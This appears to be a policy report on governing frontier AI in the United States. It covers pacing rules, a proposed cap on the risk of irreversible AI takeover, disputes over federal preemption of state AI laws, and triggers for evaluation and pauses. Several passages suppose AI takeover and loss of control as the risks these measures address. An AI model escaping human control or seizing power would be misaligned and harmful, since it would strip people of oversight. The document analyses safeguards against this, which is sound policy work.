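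The nine-month rule is the most interesting as a hedge because it automatically becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. If the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind. At five times that pace, it would be about 52 points behind. The rule would therefore be only a small burden if research never accelerated, so sceptics might accept it. It is similar to the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November, but much stricter. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, though, and safety researchers would probably want exemptions.

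A cap on risk would address the main concern most directly, but nobody can measure that risk well. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of roughly a 1% chance of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. With three companies, the total risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is enormous by aviation standards, but suggests it as a level the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China.

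The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether. Domestic pacing could therefore provide roughly a year, and anything longer would require an agreement with China.

### How a rule can close later options

Rules can also remove choices, as the proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have done. Its final version would have lasted five years instead of ten, exempted some general laws and applied only to states that took certain broadband funds. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, and California passed SB 53 a few months later. If the moratorium had survived, California would have had to choose between enforcing that law and taking the money, and perhaps nobody in an American government would now be receiving summaries of AI developers' internal use of their models.

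Congress passes so few laws that a broad ban would probably have stayed in place. Winter and Bullock recommend replacing state duties one for one, in the same bill that creates the federal versions. Each override should also wait until the federal duty is in force.

Federal *preemption*, the overriding of state law, has since moved to the executive branch. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. None of these actions is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC denies that a president or agency can override state AI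 laws.

Pressure may stop or weaken state AI laws without a court ruling. A Utah bill on frontier developers died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

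Congress has been moving towards the states' position. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, barring new state duties on developers in three areas. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a rewrite that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

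*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rewrite would require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto.

The technology industry wants one national standard. Its trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive also argues that conflicting rules burden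 small businesses most. That argument is decent when applied to rules for companies that use AI in fifty states, but much less persuasive when applied to duties that fall on perhaps ten frontier developers.

A federal minimum keeps more options open than a ceiling, but the bill should name who decides which laws are "more protective". If a state required reports within 24 hours but only of deaths, and the federal law allowed 72 hours but covered every loss of control, lawyers could argue that either one was more protective.

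### Objections to building government capacity

Libertarians worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that it won't. He and Winter reply that testing teams, reporting duties and whistleblower protection are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list, citing a dispute in which, as they see it, the US government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations.

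Supervision by politicians offers little protection if the politicians are the ones misusing the power. Precise rules help more. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed share of compute applies to every frontier company, whereas an assessor's judgement about risk could be biased against a company the government dislikes. Since officials already restrict releases without published criteria, a written threshold with a right of appeal might leave them less discretion than they have today.

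Flexible rules may also weaken democratic control, because officials can change an agency's definition without a vote. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback and note that the US Supreme Court has been limiting how much Congress can delegate. They respond that an unprepared government is more likely to improvise in secret. A trigger that a legislature has debated and passed in advance is arguably more democratic than an emergency order. This is less true if an agency can later rewrite the threshold, so the law should limit how far the agency can move it, as with the range for research spending above, and give legislators time to reject a change.

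The opposite complaint is that a low-cost programme would be too weak if research accelerated abruptly. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo want the path to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to act later may change its mind, or reach agreement only after developers have passed more dangerous milestones. Winter and Bullock say that people who want stricter rules should support better capacity anyway. That is true, but better capacity alone would not slow AI development.

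Assessments under the trigger above could fall behind if progress speeds up. At ten times the old pace, the 90 days between assessments would contain two and a half years of normal progress. Evaluators would have to repeat their work every nine days to keep up with what used to be three months of change, but METR's study of Anthropic took more than two months. Beyond some speed, perhaps five times the old pace, the developer should stop training more capable models until the evaluators have caught up.

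The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a pause now with little preparation. Writing that power into law makes the programme stronger but also makes any misuse more serious. A legislature could limit each pause to 30 days unless it votes to extend it. For comparison, OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks and 11 days.
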